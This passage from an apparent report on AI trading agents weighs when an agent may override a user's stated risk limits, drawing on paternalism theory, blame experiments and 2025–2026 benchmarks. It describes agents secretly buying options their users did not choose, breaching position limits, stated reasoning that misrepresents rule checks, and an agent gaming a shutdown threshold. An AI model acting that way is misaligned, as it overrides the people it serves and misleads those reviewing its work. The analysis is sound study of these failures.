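The studies can't show whether people would blame a harmless override, since every story ends in a death. Swerving into a pedestrian is also an obvious mistake, whereas many investors would happily take the gamble in R. But the findings do suggest that a developer shouldn't expect people to judge a wrongful override more leniently because software carried it out. Participants rated either the car or the company that designed it, and the published figures combine these ratings, so they don't show whether people would blame the car or the company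 more.

### When obedience is the fault

The same studies also tested missed interventions, in which the main driver is heading for a pedestrian and the second driver does not override. When a human was driving and a machine should have stepped in, the machine received an average rating of 53.4 in the first study. Participants did not fully excuse the machine for leaving the human's mistake alone.

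Participants blamed the machine less because a human was involved. When both drivers were machines, the average blame rating was 68. Across the first two studies, participants rated human drivers about 17 points higher in blame than machines when both drivers had made a mistake. The gap was about 11 points in one later study and about 3 in another, which had 2,000 participants.

A backup driver's job is to correct mistakes, whereas a trading agent's job usually includes following its user's limits. Still, obeying a foolish instruction can be a fault if the agent has reason to know it is foolish. If the bold user in case A has told the agent that she needs the $10,000 for rent, and it buys R without mentioning the obvious danger, she is responsible for the instruction, but the developer is responsible for the agent's failure to warn her.

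The developer's failure to include a warning can matter a great deal. If 1,000 users in the bold user's position take R, about 400 of them will lose $3,000. If a warning would have persuaded half of them to choose S, the developer could have prevented about 200 of those losses. The bold user therefore has a stronger complaint than she did when she could afford the loss, but a weaker one than the cautious user, because she agreed to the gamble.

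An instruction can also be foolish because it is too cautious. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that someone who always picks the safest investment for her pension will very probably end up with much less than if she had accepted some risk. Her caution about each investment may conflict with her caution about being poor in old age. The developer in case C could argue that its agent was saving the user from this mistake.

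Suppose she puts her whole account into the same option ten times in a row, and the results are independent. If she always takes S and it never has a bad result, which is the most likely outcome, she ends up with

$$\$10{,}000 \times 1.03^{10} \approx \$13{,}440$$

If she always takes R, she will most likely win six times and lose four times, which leaves her with

$$\$10{,}000 \times 1.4^{6} \times 0.7^{4} \approx \$18{,}080$$

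R has a 37% chance of winning five times or fewer, which would leave her with less than she started with. So although this argument for R looks good, a sensible person could see these figures and still choose S. Her limit may be a mistake, but the agent could show her the figures in a few seconds, so it should talk to her about the limit rather than gamble with her money first.

Makins raises the harder case of a habitual risk-seeker who wishes he weren't one. If he tells his agent to double the stakes after a bad day, obeying would not respect what he wants on reflection. Makins notes that people are generally free to make unwise choices about their own health, but leaves open whether others must make such choices for them. But an agent that can disregard any instruction its user wouldn't endorse on reflection has an excuse for almost any override. It would be safer to let the user set a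 rule in advance, such as a day's delay before the agent raises the stakes.

Obeying the user can deserve more blame than overriding them when other people are at risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues think it would be unacceptable for a self-driving car to copy an owner who cuts across lanes of traffic. If the car does so and injures another driver, its developer can't defend itself by saying the car did what its owner wanted.

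## Whether an override towards caution is easier to excuse than one towards risk

In case D, the bold user's instruction pointed to R, but the agent bought S. She made $300, while R would have made her $4,000. Nobody else was at risk, so the agent had only her to protect. Many people would still find this easier to forgive than case C, where the agent gambled with a cautious user's savings. If an agent is going to get a user's instructions wrong, being too careful with her money seems better than being too reckless.

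### What makes an override paternalistic

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin defines acting paternalistically as interfering with another person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because one believes it will be good for them.

An AI agent may have no beliefs, so the last condition has to concern the developer's reasons. If a developer trains its agent to avoid large losses because the developer thinks users come to regret them, and the agent buys S for the bold user, the override is paternalistic. If another company's agent buys S because it misread 40% as 4%, the override is just a mistake. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a reckless agent can expose its developer to legal and reputational trouble, so a company might also cap its agent's risk to avoid lawsuits and bad reviews from customers who lose money. An override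 for that reason is self-protective, and the user gives up expected return so that the company gets fewer complaints.

Developers often want to protect both their users and themselves. Dworkin himself asks whether "only" is too strict when motives are mixed. A rough test is whether the developer would keep the cap if no customer could sue or complain about a loss.

D also does not obviously interfere with the user's liberty. In one of Dworkin's examples, a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money leaves it to another child, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interests. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say that the father limited anyone's freedom. A company that openly sells only cautious agents is similar, because nobody has a right to a bold agent. But the $10,000 in case D belongs to the user. If the agent accepts her instruction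 and buys S without telling her, it keeps her from buying R herself. *Internal and External Paternalism* adopts a broader definition that also covers interfering with someone's decision-making contrary to her preferences, and D would easily meet that definition.

Neither definition requires the interference to be cautious. If the developer in case C has its agent buy R because the developer believes that timid investors end up poor in old age, that override is paternalistic too. So good intentions can't explain why D would be easier to excuse than C.

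Dworkin distinguishes weak from strong paternalism. A weak paternalist interferes only with means that are likely to defeat a person's own ends, for instance by making someone wear a seat belt when she prefers safety to convenience. A strong paternalist also overrules the ends themselves, for instance by making a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if she cares more about the wind in her hair than about safety. The bold user wants the highest expected return, and R offers it. She hasn't made a mistake about the means, so only a strong paternalist could defend buying S for her.

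### Caution when the user has said nothing

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) defends her Risk Principle. Under this principle, someone who chooses for another person should assume that the person has the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk. If the chooser knows that the person's attitude is different, the chooser should use that attitude instead.

In Buchak's example, a carpool driver discovers that the back seat belts don't work. He would need everyone's permission to drive them in that car, but he doesn't need their permission to fix the belts and arrive late, even if it turns out that all the passengers would have preferred to ride without belts. Buchak thinks that we should choose for others in a way no one could fault, and that no one can fault the driver for fixing the belts.

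She doesn't think that only the worst case matters. Her tentative guess is that a person can reasonably care up to about five times as much about the worse half of the possible results as about the better half. In her formula for risk-weighted expected utility, *r(p) = p²·⁵* comes close to that. If the user has told the agent nothing about risk, and dollars are a fair measure of what she cares about, the two options then score

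$$REU(R) = 7{,}000 + 0.6^{2.5} \times 7{,}000 \approx 8{,}952$$

$$REU(S) = 9{,}000 + 0.95^{2.5} \times 1{,}300 \approx 10{,}144$$

The agent should therefore buy S. If R's chance of winning were above about 73% instead of 60%, R would score higher than S even under this very cautious attitude, and the agent could buy it without asking the user.

The default also matters most for single large gambles, because repeating a gamble makes the total more predictable. If the agent split the $10,000 into 100 independent bets of $100, each on R's terms, the expected profit would be $1,200 and the chance of losing money overall would be well under 0.1%. Almost any reasonable person would accept those odds, so the principle would allow it.

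Buchak (2017) argues in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* that knowing what most people want isn't enough to set the default aside. If you are buying ice cream for an acquaintance and learn that most people prefer chocolate, that is reason enough to buy chocolate. But if most people would take a gamble and a sizable minority would refuse, you shouldn't take it for your acquaintance. By this standard, an agent shouldn't buy R for a 25-year-old who hasn't stated a preference just because most people her age are bold. In the later paper, Buchak is less sure and allows that facts about a person's group might sometimes be good evidence of what that person wants.

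The bold user in case D stated a preference, so by the same principle the agent should buy R. Suppose we change the carpool story so that the passengers call the driver and say they know about the belts and would rather ride without them than miss their flight. He may refuse to drive them. But if he says he is on his way and then stops at a garage, they can fault him when they miss the flight.

Buchak leaves open whether we must defer to an unreasonable attitude to risk. That doesn't help the developer in D, because the bold user just wants the highest expected return within her 40% limit, and some decision theorists consider maximizing expected return the only rational policy.

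### Whether caution really is beyond reproach

Buchak admits that she can't explain why people who end up badly off can fault us for not making their result better, but people who end up well off can't. Decision theory doesn't obviously suggest this difference. She defends the principle by arguing that it fits how we make decisions for others and which complaints we consider reasonable.

Evidence about how people make decisions for others supports Buchak less. Chakravarty, Harrison and colleagues (2005), in *Are You Risk Averse Over Other People's Money?*, found that people took more risk for an anonymous stranger than for themselves, and more than they believed the stranger would want. In one of two experiments in *Risky Choices on Behalf of Others*, participants used weather forecasts to decide whether to salt roads. Those who decided for a stranger became less cautious when they had to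 justify their decisions, whereas we would expect them to become more cautious if nobody could fault caution. Buchak could reply that people often do things for which others would rightly criticize them. Still, these results make it harder to base the principle on what people actually do.

A better explanation might come from comparing one person's possible futures to different people. Buchak suggests that an attitude to risk can be seen as a view about justice among a person's possible future selves. In a conference talk, she argued that taking risks for someone is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens across people (Buchak 2026). A user who ends up with $7,000 would then have a stronger claim on the agent's concern than the same user with $14,000, much as a poor person may have a stronger claim to help than a rich one. This explains why an agent should be careful when it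 is guessing. In D, however, the user had already decided how to trade off her possible futures, and only she would live in any of them.

### What each override costs

The table compares each override with what obedience would have given the user, assuming that the results of R and S are independent.

| R pays | S pays | Chance | Effect of buying S in case D | Effect of buying R in case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
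| $14,000 | $10,300 | 57% | −$3,700 | +$3,700 |
| $14,000 | $9,000 | 3% | −$5,000 | +$5,000 |
| $7,000 | $10,300 | 38% | +$3,300 | −$3,300 |
| $7,000 | $9,000 | 2% | +$2,000 | −$2,000 |

On average, the override in D costs the bold user $965, and the override in C gains the cautious user the same amount. By expected value alone, the agent in C did its user a favor. The objection to its override is that it raised her chance of losing more than 10% from zero to 40%. The agent in D lowered its user's chance of such a loss from 40% to zero, but she had already said she would accept a loss of that size.

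The two overrides cost about the same when each is measured by the user's own attitude to risk. The bold user goes by expected return, so D costs her $965. For a cautious user with *r(p) = p²*, being put into R is like losing $653 for certain, and for one with the most cautious attitude that Buchak seems to consider reasonable, it is like losing $1,192. Whether C is worse than D by this measure therefore depends on how cautious the cautious user is.

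Clatterbuck and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the Risk Principle, which they think counts the harm of exposing people to bad results but not the harm of depriving them of good ones. They imagine a financial planner who is more cautious than the client. If the investments lose money, the client can hardly complain, since her own preferences would have made a loss more likely, but she can complain that the planner took away a chance of high returns. Future income is the same kind of thing as income she already has, so Clatterbuck and colleagues see no reason why losing existing income should matter much more than missing out on future income. Assuming that it does already means taking a strongly risk-averse view.

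They compare setting a default for unknown users to choosing a tuberculosis test. One kit misses 10% of sick patients and gives false alarms for 1% of healthy ones, while the other misses 1% and gives false alarms for 10%. The second kit is better if leaving a sick person untreated is worse than treating a healthy one.

We can do the same for silent users. If the agent buys S for someone who turns out to be bold, the error costs her $965 by her own standards. If it buys R for someone who turns out to be cautious, with *r(p) = p²*, the error costs $653. Treating these amounts as equally important to both, S is the better default only if at least this share of users is cautious:

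$$\frac{965}{965 + 653} \approx 0.60$$

With the more cautious attitude, the share falls to about 45%. In Holt and Laury's experiments, 56 to 81% of participants made risk-averse choices, so S could well be the right default, although some mildly risk-averse people would prefer R. This defense of caution is more modest than Buchak's, because it would fail if most users were bold.

### Losses and forgone gains

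People usually measure a result against what they already have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a savings plan called Save More Tomorrow, in which employees agree to put part of their future raises into a pension. They accept this more readily than a cut in their current pay, though both leave them with less to spend than they could have had.

In the unlucky version of case C, the user's balance falls below the $10,000 she started with, so she feels a loss. The bold user's balance in D rises, so her missing $3,700 feels more like a prize she didn't win. But if S would have paid $10,300, the user in C is only $3,300 worse off than if the agent had obeyed her, so by that comparison the user in D has lost more.

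Courts make a similar distinction. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote Levy's observation that people are more likely to be entitled to compensation for actual losses than for missed chances of gain, and they note that risk aversion has been used to explain this. The distinction isn't absolute, since a Californian court can hold a trustee liable for profits the trust would have made without the trustee's breach.

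Courts also have practical reasons to be careful about forgone gains. An account statement doesn't show what the client would have bought. If she gave no instructions, she could wait to see which investment did best and then claim she had wanted that one. The bold user can't do this, because her instruction was on record before anyone knew how R would turn out, and anyone can look up R's price.

Losing money hurts people more than gaining the same amount helps them, because each additional dollar is worth less to someone who has more. But this doesn't justify buying S in case D. Suppose the $10,000 is all the bold user has, and that the value of money to her is its logarithm, so that every doubling of her wealth is worth the same. R is still better for her, because it is worth as much to her as a certain $10,610, and S as much as a certain $10,231.

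A loss is sometimes especially damaging because people have made plans around the money. Without $3,000 of her savings, the cautious user may have to give up the apartment she was about to buy, whereas few people make firm commitments that depend on winning a gamble. But a bold user might need $13,000 by the end of the month for her own deposit, in which case S is certain to leave her without an apartment. The damage depends on how much money each user needs and when, and a general rule that losses count for more is a poor substitute for knowing this. If the developer used such a rule to answer the bold user's complaint, it would be applying an attitude to risk that she had told the agent not to use.

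### Blame for a safe choice

An agent that plays it safe may still be blamed. Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013), in *Why Blame?*, tested this with students from introductory economics courses. In each round, one student (the agent) chose between a lottery and a certain payment on behalf of another (the principal). In the first round, the choice was between a 25% chance of $30 and $9 for sure. Someone then rolled a four-sided die in front of everybody, so the principal learned whether the lottery would have won even if the agent had turned it down.

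Next, the principal could give up to $15 of the experimenters' money to the agent and to a third person, another agent picked at random. Principals couldn't keep what they didn't give away, so they gained nothing by giving less. The third person was included to distinguish blame from disappointment, since a disappointed principal might give less to everyone, while one who blamed the agent would give less to the agent in particular.

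The main results come from 114 principals who made ten decisions each. When the agent had chosen the certain payment, the die made no difference to what the principal earned. But after adjusting for the payoff and for how good the choice had been, principals gave the agent $1.67 less if the lottery would have won. They gave the third person about $1.83 more in the same situation, so a bad mood alone doesn't explain the smaller payment to the agent. Their ratings of how they felt about the agent's choice followed the same pattern.

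Principals paid agents who chose the lottery $4.42 less when it lost than when it won. They also rewarded good decisions, paying about 49 cents more for each dollar of expected value that the agent's choice added. But on average, an agent who chose sensibly could still lose more from an unlucky roll than the sensible choice had earned.

Gurdal and colleagues ran two more versions, with 250 students, in which principals rewarded agents with their own money. In the first ten rounds, agents who had chosen the safe option still got less when the lottery would have won than when it would have lost. The difference was $0.79 when giving an agent a dollar cost the principal a dollar, and $1.07 when it cost 33 cents. For agents who had chosen the lottery, the corresponding differences were about $2.51 and $1.72.

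In all three versions, principals reacted more strongly to a lost gamble than to a missed win. This fits the feeling that caution is easier to excuse, but the two reactions aren't fully comparable, because the lottery's result changed a principal's own payoff only if the agent had chosen the lottery. No statistical adjustment can fully remove that difference. The principals also hadn't told their agents what they wanted. The bold user in D had told hers, so she has a reason to object to S that the principals lacked.

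The user may never notice that she has a reason to complain. Gurdal's principals watched the die, but a user whose agent bought S sees a $300 profit and probably nothing about R. If 1,000 agents each made the same override, R would have won for about 600 of their users, many of whom would be satisfied because they didn't know this. Since users mostly complain about losses they can see, a developer that counts complaints will find far fewer about overrides towards caution than about overrides towards risk, even though the bold users are losing an average of $965 each. This makes D easier to get away with, but not easier to excuse. The developer could remove this advantage by showing users which option their instructions would have selected and how it turned out.

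### When an agent may hold back

A cautious override is often easier to undo than a risky one, which is an advantage even if losses are no worse than forgone gains. If the agent waits until morning to buy R, the user can usually still buy it then. If it buys R overnight and R falls, she can't recover the $3,000 by saying she had changed her mind.

John Stuart Mill's example of a damaged bridge, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to explain soft paternalism, has this structure. A man is about to cross the bridge, and we can't warn him because he doesn't speak our language. A soft paternalist thinks we may hold him back to find out whether he knows about the danger, but must let him cross if he knows and still wants to.

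Applied to trading, this supports a pause when the agent has evidence that the user is confused. Perhaps she entered a 40% limit today but wrote last week that she couldn't afford to lose more than $1,000. Suppose that waiting for her answer carries a 10% chance that R will no longer be available, and that S will be. If she really is bold, the wait costs her $96.50 on average, a tenth of $965. If she is really cautious, with *r(p) = p²*, buying R at once costs her $653. Waiting is then the better choice as long as the chance that she is cautious is more than

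$$\frac{96.5}{96.5 + 653} \approx 0.13$$

The agent would need to be about 60% sure that the user was cautious before buying S without asking. So a modest suspicion can justify asking her even when it is far too weak to justify an override.

Sometimes the agent can't ask, for example when the user is on a plane and the exchange announces that trading in R will close in five minutes. If her instruction is clear and nothing suggests confusion, the agent should buy R, because missing the deadline is as final as buying. But if the news that led to the closure also makes R's odds impossible to estimate, the agent has a good reason to hold back. She accepted a possible loss of 40% in exchange for a high expected return, and the agent can no longer tell whether R offers one. It should tell her what it did as soon as she lands.

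Cases with extreme stakes are harder to judge. A hard paternalist, in Dworkin's terms, thinks we may sometimes stop the man at the bridge even if he knows exactly what he is doing. Someone who holds that view might let an agent protect a user who wants to gamble her insulin money. But the agent can usually protect her by warning her or declining the trade, so even then it has little reason to secretly buy something else. A $3,000 loss that the bold user can afford is far less serious.

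The safest basis for caution is a limit that the user agreed to in advance. People sometimes know that they will want to do something they would later regret, and the contractualist argument that Dworkin describes would allow interference that we would all accept if we thought about it with suitable knowledge. An actual agreement is a better basis, because the agent then has the user's consent. The bold user might decide on Sunday that if her account ever falls by 30%, the agent should buy only options like S for the next month. If the account falls that far on Wednesday and she demands R on Thursday, the agent can remind her of the rule and keep to it, provided she knew on Sunday that she wouldn't be able to cancel it immediately.

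A cautious default is different again, because the user can change it whenever she likes. The app could show S first, with R one tap away and the odds of both on the screen. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler call this a nudge, since it makes one choice more likely without forbidding the others or making them much more expensive. If the developer in case D had done this, the bold user could have ignored the suggestion and bought R.

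## Whether the risk taken was the one the user chose

In cases A to D, each user's instruction is clear, and so is whether R or S fits it. Real instructions are often harder to apply, so after a loss the user and the developer may sincerely disagree about whether the agent followed them. Since cases A and C differ only in the instruction, nobody can say who is to blame without first settling that disagreement.

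### Ten bets within a 10% limit

Suppose a user writes "never risk more than 10%", and the agent makes ten bets in a row that can each lose 10% of what is left. If it loses all ten, her $10,000 becomes

$$\$10{,}000 \times 0.9^{10} \approx \$3{,}487$$

which is a loss of 65%. The developer can point out that no bet risked more than 10%. The user can reply that she set a limit of 10% and has lost nearly two-thirds of her money.

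The two readings can lead to different results even without such terrible luck. Suppose each bet is equally likely to lose 10% or gain 12%, and the results are independent. The agent will lose all ten only about once in 1,000 tries. But it has about a 38% chance of winning four or fewer, which would leave the user down at least 16%. So an agent that keeps to 10% on every bet can expose her to almost the same chance of losing more than 10% as R does.

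Applying the limit to the whole account causes other problems. If the first bet loses, she has $9,000 left and the agent can't take any more risk. She may be annoyed if her money stays in cash for the rest of the year because of one bad day. She might also have meant 10% below the account's highest value, or 10% a month. And if she meant that there should be no chance of losing more than 10%, she has ruled out almost every share. The agent then has to treat some chance as small enough to ignore, and she probably hasn't told it how small.

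### Who answers for an unclear instruction

The user could have added "of the whole account" to her sentence, but people find it hard to notice that their own words are ambiguous when they have only one meaning in mind. The developer is better placed to notice the ambiguity, because it sees the same phrase from thousands of users and hears from those who meant something else. If the app has a box labeled "maximum loss", the developer also chose the ambiguous words, and could easily have added "per trade" and a note that ten such losses in a row would cost 65% of the account.

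The agent could have asked her what she meant. We would criticize a human broker who guessed when he could have called, but if an AI agent can't be to blame, the developer is responsible for its failure to ask. The agent should ask about a vague instruction only when the plausible readings lead to different trades and the difference matters. Both the per-trade and the whole-account readings allow the first of the ten bets. If that bet loses, only the per-trade reading allows the second, so the agent should ask before placing it.

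A developer that earns a fee on every trade has a further reason to be careful about how its agent interprets instructions. If the agent always chooses the interpretation that allows more trading, users can reasonably doubt that the agent was trying to work out what they meant.

### Measuring how much risk a person will take

A developer may not be able to avoid these disputes by measuring each user's risk attitude. In the third paper of their report, Clatterbuck and colleagues review methods for doing this and find that the most precise ones are also among the least reliable.

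One method is the price list, which Holt and Laury used in their experiments. Each of its ten rows offers a choice between a safer option that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff is 10% in the first row and rises by ten percentage points with each row. Someone who goes by expected value picks the safer option in the first four rows and then switches. A cautious person with *r(p) = p²* would switch in the seventh row. The list takes some effort to complete, and the order and range of the rows may influence where people switch.

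Other methods ask for fewer or simpler choices. Researchers can show people random pairs of lotteries and estimate their attitudes to risk statistically, or ask them to pick a favorite lottery from a short list. In one survey, people imagined winning €100,000 and said how much they would put into an asset equally likely to double or halve in two years.

Methods of measuring people's attitudes to risk disagree. People appear more cautious when selling lotteries than when buying them, and they behave differently when choosing between two lotteries than when pricing each one. The methods also rank people differently, so one user can appear bolder than another on one test and more cautious on the next. This is harder for a developer to correct than a method that makes everyone look a little too bold.

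Choices about imaginary money are also a poor guide to choices about real money. Holt and Laury's participants were more cautious when they would actually receive the money. Raising the stakes made them more cautious still, but only when the payoffs were real. A quiz that new users take before depositing any money may therefore make them look bolder than they are. If the developer worked out the bold user's 40% limit from such a quiz, an agent that buys R may be taking a risk she would not take with her own money.

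Simply asking people how willing they are to take risks works better. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans by Thomas Dohmen and colleagues, the answers were a fairly reliable guide to people's general attitude to risk and predicted their behavior in experiments with real money. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest using a rating from 0 to 10 to put each user in one of five broad classes, then adjusting the agent separately for each kind of decision, because someone who arrives at the airport at the last minute may be very careful with her pension.

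A trading app can also look at what the user has done with her own money. Those choices were real and resemble the ones the agent will make. But the app can infer too much from them. If she has never bought bonds, she may have rejected them or never considered them.

With only five classes, a developer can't reliably tell a user who would accept a 30% loss from one who would accept 40%. If the developer had to infer a user's attitude and the agent turned out slightly too bold, calling that an override would be harsh. But the cautious user's 10% limit is an explicit instruction, and the agent should keep to it even if it is a poor measure of how she feels about risk. Similarly, if a customer orders a medium shirt, the shop should send a medium even if it thinks a large would fit better.

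### Short-term and long-term caution

A user who is cautious about each investment may also fear being poor in old age, and an agent can't fully respect both attitudes.

In a hypothetical run of the Charles Schwab portfolios, $10,000 grew to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio, whose worst loss was 14%, and to $892,000 in the aggressive one, whose worst loss was 44.4%. Suppose a user tells her agent that she couldn't stand to lose more than 15% and that she is afraid of being poor at 70. If the agent goes only by her first statement, it picks the conservative portfolio, which ended with less than half as much money as the aggressive one.

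The developer might argue that her fear of poverty is what she really cares about. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish the preferences people state, those that best explain what they do, and the "deep" ones that would best satisfy their values. They set deep preferences aside for now because these are the hardest to discover, so the developer would need very good evidence for its claim.

The agent would do better to ask the user when she needs the money. She might set a 10% limit on next year's apartment deposit and a 40% limit on her pension, which would remove much of the conflict. If it is all pension money, the agent can show her both sets of figures and let her choose.

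Current models may not consider a user's circumstances unless prompted. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that language models giving investment advice relied mainly on the client's stated risk tolerance and gave little weight to age, income or time horizon.

### How closely agents keep to a stated tolerance

Even if the user knows how much risk she wants to take, the agent may not follow her preference. Models differ in their default attitudes to risk. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), Llama's answers to an investor questionnaire were fairly conservative, Gemini's were moderate and GPT's were moderately aggressive. All three models' answers shifted when the researchers assigned them a different risk tolerance.

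The shift can be larger or smaller than a user would expect. In the auction experiments in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), agents told to be risk-averse set much the same prices as agents given no instruction, while agents told to seek risk set higher prices. This fits Jake Nesler's experience of having to push his agent out of large, stable companies. In the lottery task in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), agents normally switched to the risky option once its reward reached about 125 tokens, but they switched at 20 when the prompt described them as risk-taking. Slight changes of wording could also have large and unpredictable effects, so an agent asked to take slightly more risk may take much more.

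Instructions about risk can also cause plain mistakes. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested models in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best policy is to bid what the item is worth to you, however bold or cautious you are. But telling Claude to seek risk led it to bid far too much. If a user asks her agent to be bold and it overpays like this, it hasn't taken the kind of risk she asked for.

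These are mostly one-off choices, whereas a trading agent has to keep to its limits for weeks. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in live stock and cryptocurrency markets for about 30 days with simulated money. In one part of the test, each agent had strict rules, such as limits on borrowing and on how much of a single asset it could hold. Pass rates ranged from 61% for Qwen3-Max to 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is far worse than the 2% breach rate imagined for case C, although a pass rate on several rules isn't directly comparable to a breach rate on one loss limit.

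In many breaches of the single-asset limit, the agent considered the rule but incorrectly added up its existing holdings, its new order and the latest price changes. Users couldn't have spotted the problem from their balances, because DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both earned about 5.7%, though their pass rates were 88% and 68%.

*FinPersona-Bench* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models over 200 days in a simulated market. Each agent had one of three mandates, ranging from preserving capital to aggressive growth. When prices were flat, the share each agent held in cash was on average 39 percentage points from its mandate's target. Repeating the mandate at every step reduced the average gap to 34 points. This helped the most cautious agents in 17 of the 18 models but made the aggressive ones worse in 16, apparently because it encouraged them to trade when there was no reason to.

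Safder and colleagues conclude that a mandate gradually loses its influence as market information accumulates, but that explanation is doubtful because they describe the basic agent as stateless. At each step it received the full mandate and the current state of the market, so there was no long history to weaken the mandate's influence. They also had to interpret the mandates, and took "preserve capital" to require holding everything in cash. A user who gave that instruction might accept holding a few shares, so part of the measured drift may be a difference of interpretation.

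Limits outside the model seem to work better. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) examined agents with programmed trading rules and found that 97.5% of losses stayed within the declared budgets, with a single breach of a position limit. No agent increased its risk after losing money. The measures differ too much from those in *LiveMACE* for a direct comparison, but two other papers also recommend external limits. *Agentic Trading* (2026) calls for controls that the model can't bypass and that can stop a bad order before it reaches the market. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) recommends limiting cash and exposure in both the prompt and the account.

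Programming a limit also requires deciding what the instruction means. An engineer can't write a check for "never risk more than 10%" without deciding 10% of what. The developer then has no good reason to keep that decision from the user.

### Risk-taking that nobody chose

An agent can also become bold or cautious without being told to. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, prove this for an agent that only maximizes its expected total reward. The agent must stop if its budget runs out. It ignores any loss beyond what it has left, although the person it works for may have to bear that loss.

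In one of their examples, a silver coin always pays $1, while a gold coin is equally likely to win or lose $10. Suppose the agent has $1 and one round to play. With silver, it ends up with $2. By its own accounting, gold is worth

$$0.5 \times \$11 + 0.5 \times \$0 = \$5.50$$

but if the user has to cover the debt, gold is worth only

$$0.5 \times \$11 + 0.5 \times (-\$9) = \$1$$

to her. The agent should therefore pick gold by its own accounting, and she would want silver.

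When many rounds remain, a small budget has the opposite effect. An agent that goes broke loses all its later rewards, so it may refuse even gambles with a higher expected value. If its budget is large enough, it goes back to maximizing expected value. The same agent can look reckless, timid or neutral depending on how much money and how many rounds it has left.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave the coin game to five language models, starting with $1. With three rounds to play, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose gold when they had room to reason at length. With ten rounds, all five models chose silver. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this as an illustration, not statistical evidence, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The prompt was also ambiguous because it specified that play would stop when the money ran out but not who would pay the remaining $9. A model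 that assumed nobody would pay may have understood the game correctly.

A safety limit meant to protect the cautious user could also give the agent a reason to gamble. Suppose the developer shuts the agent down if her account falls to $9,000, scores it on its profit at the end of the month, and ignores losses beyond the shutdown point. If the account stands at $9,050 on the last day, the agent's score can fall by only $50, so choosing R adds almost no risk to the score. But a sudden fall in R could take the account far below $9,000 before the shutdown took effect.

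A heavier penalty for large losses wouldn't help in their model, because the agent never counts a loss beyond its remaining budget. The developer can instead increase the reward for options that can't produce the bad result, or have the agent plan over a longer period. Somebody at the company chose the shutdown point and the monthly score that led to this gambling, though nobody chose the gambling itself. Now that the effect is known, a careful developer would test what its agent does just above the limit and just before the deadline.

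### When approval is more than a formality

Asking the user to approve each trade lets her reject risks she didn't choose, but her approval covers only what the message told her. If the message omits or misstates R's possible loss, her approval does little to show that she chose that risk.

A message can also describe each trade accurately and still mislead her. In the ten-bet example, the agent might ask her ten times to approve a trade that risks 10%, and she could say yes every time without realizing how the losses add up. After two losses, a better message would be "You are down 19%. This trade could take you to 27%." If she approved that, it would be hard for her to claim that she had meant to limit her total losses to 10% of the account.

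Frequent requests make approval less meaningful. If an agent breaches its limit in 2% of trades, a user who spends 30 seconds on each of 1,000 requests will need more than eight hours to find about 20 breaches. If she had to approve only the trades outside her limit, she could review those 20 in ten minutes. The check for breaches has to run outside the model, because an agent that has miscounted its holdings won't detect that it needs approval.

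She must also be able to say no. If the agent proposes R again every ten minutes until she gives in, her final yes is weak evidence that she chose the risk. If nearly all users approve within two seconds, the developer has good reason to think they aren't reading. It could test this by occasionally proposing a clearly unsuitable trade that it will never carry out. A developer that knows its users approve everything can't use their approval to show that they chose the risk.

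### What a reviewer would need to see

After a loss, a complaints panel or court needs the right records to decide whether the agent took the risk its user chose. Five are especially useful.

| Record | What a reviewer can decide from it |
|---|---|
| The instruction, any changes to it, and the wording the app offered | What the user asked for, and who chose the words |
| The agent's reading of it, in exact terms | Whether the user and the agent had the same limit in mind |
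| The odds and possible losses the agent estimated | Whether the loss was bad luck or the result of a misjudged gamble |
| The alternatives available | Whether the agent could have stayed within her tolerance |
| The warnings and questions, with her replies | Whether she knew about the risk and accepted it |

The system should save these before anyone knows the result, in a form that neither side can change later. The model's own explanation isn't enough. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, many of DeepSeek's trades followed the rules even though its stated reasoning showed little sign that it had checked the rules, and some of that reasoning relied on incorrect holdings. Balances and prices should therefore come directly from the broker.

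One trade can't show whether the agent's odds were right. If the agent estimated a 40% chance of a loss, both a loss and a win are consistent with that estimate. But among 1,000 independent trades with the same estimate, about 400 should lose money. If 600 do, the agent has been understating the risk. Only the developer is likely to have data on enough trades to check this, so a reviewer should ask for the developer's figures as well as the user's account.

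In the ten-bet dispute, the most important record is of how the agent interpreted the limit. If the app told the user at the start that 10% applied to each trade and could add up to a 65% loss, the agent followed an instruction she had good reason to understand. If the agent first applied the limit to the whole account and dropped that interpretation after the first loss, it overrode her. If no such record exists, the user shouldn't lose the dispute for lack of proof, because only the developer could have kept one.
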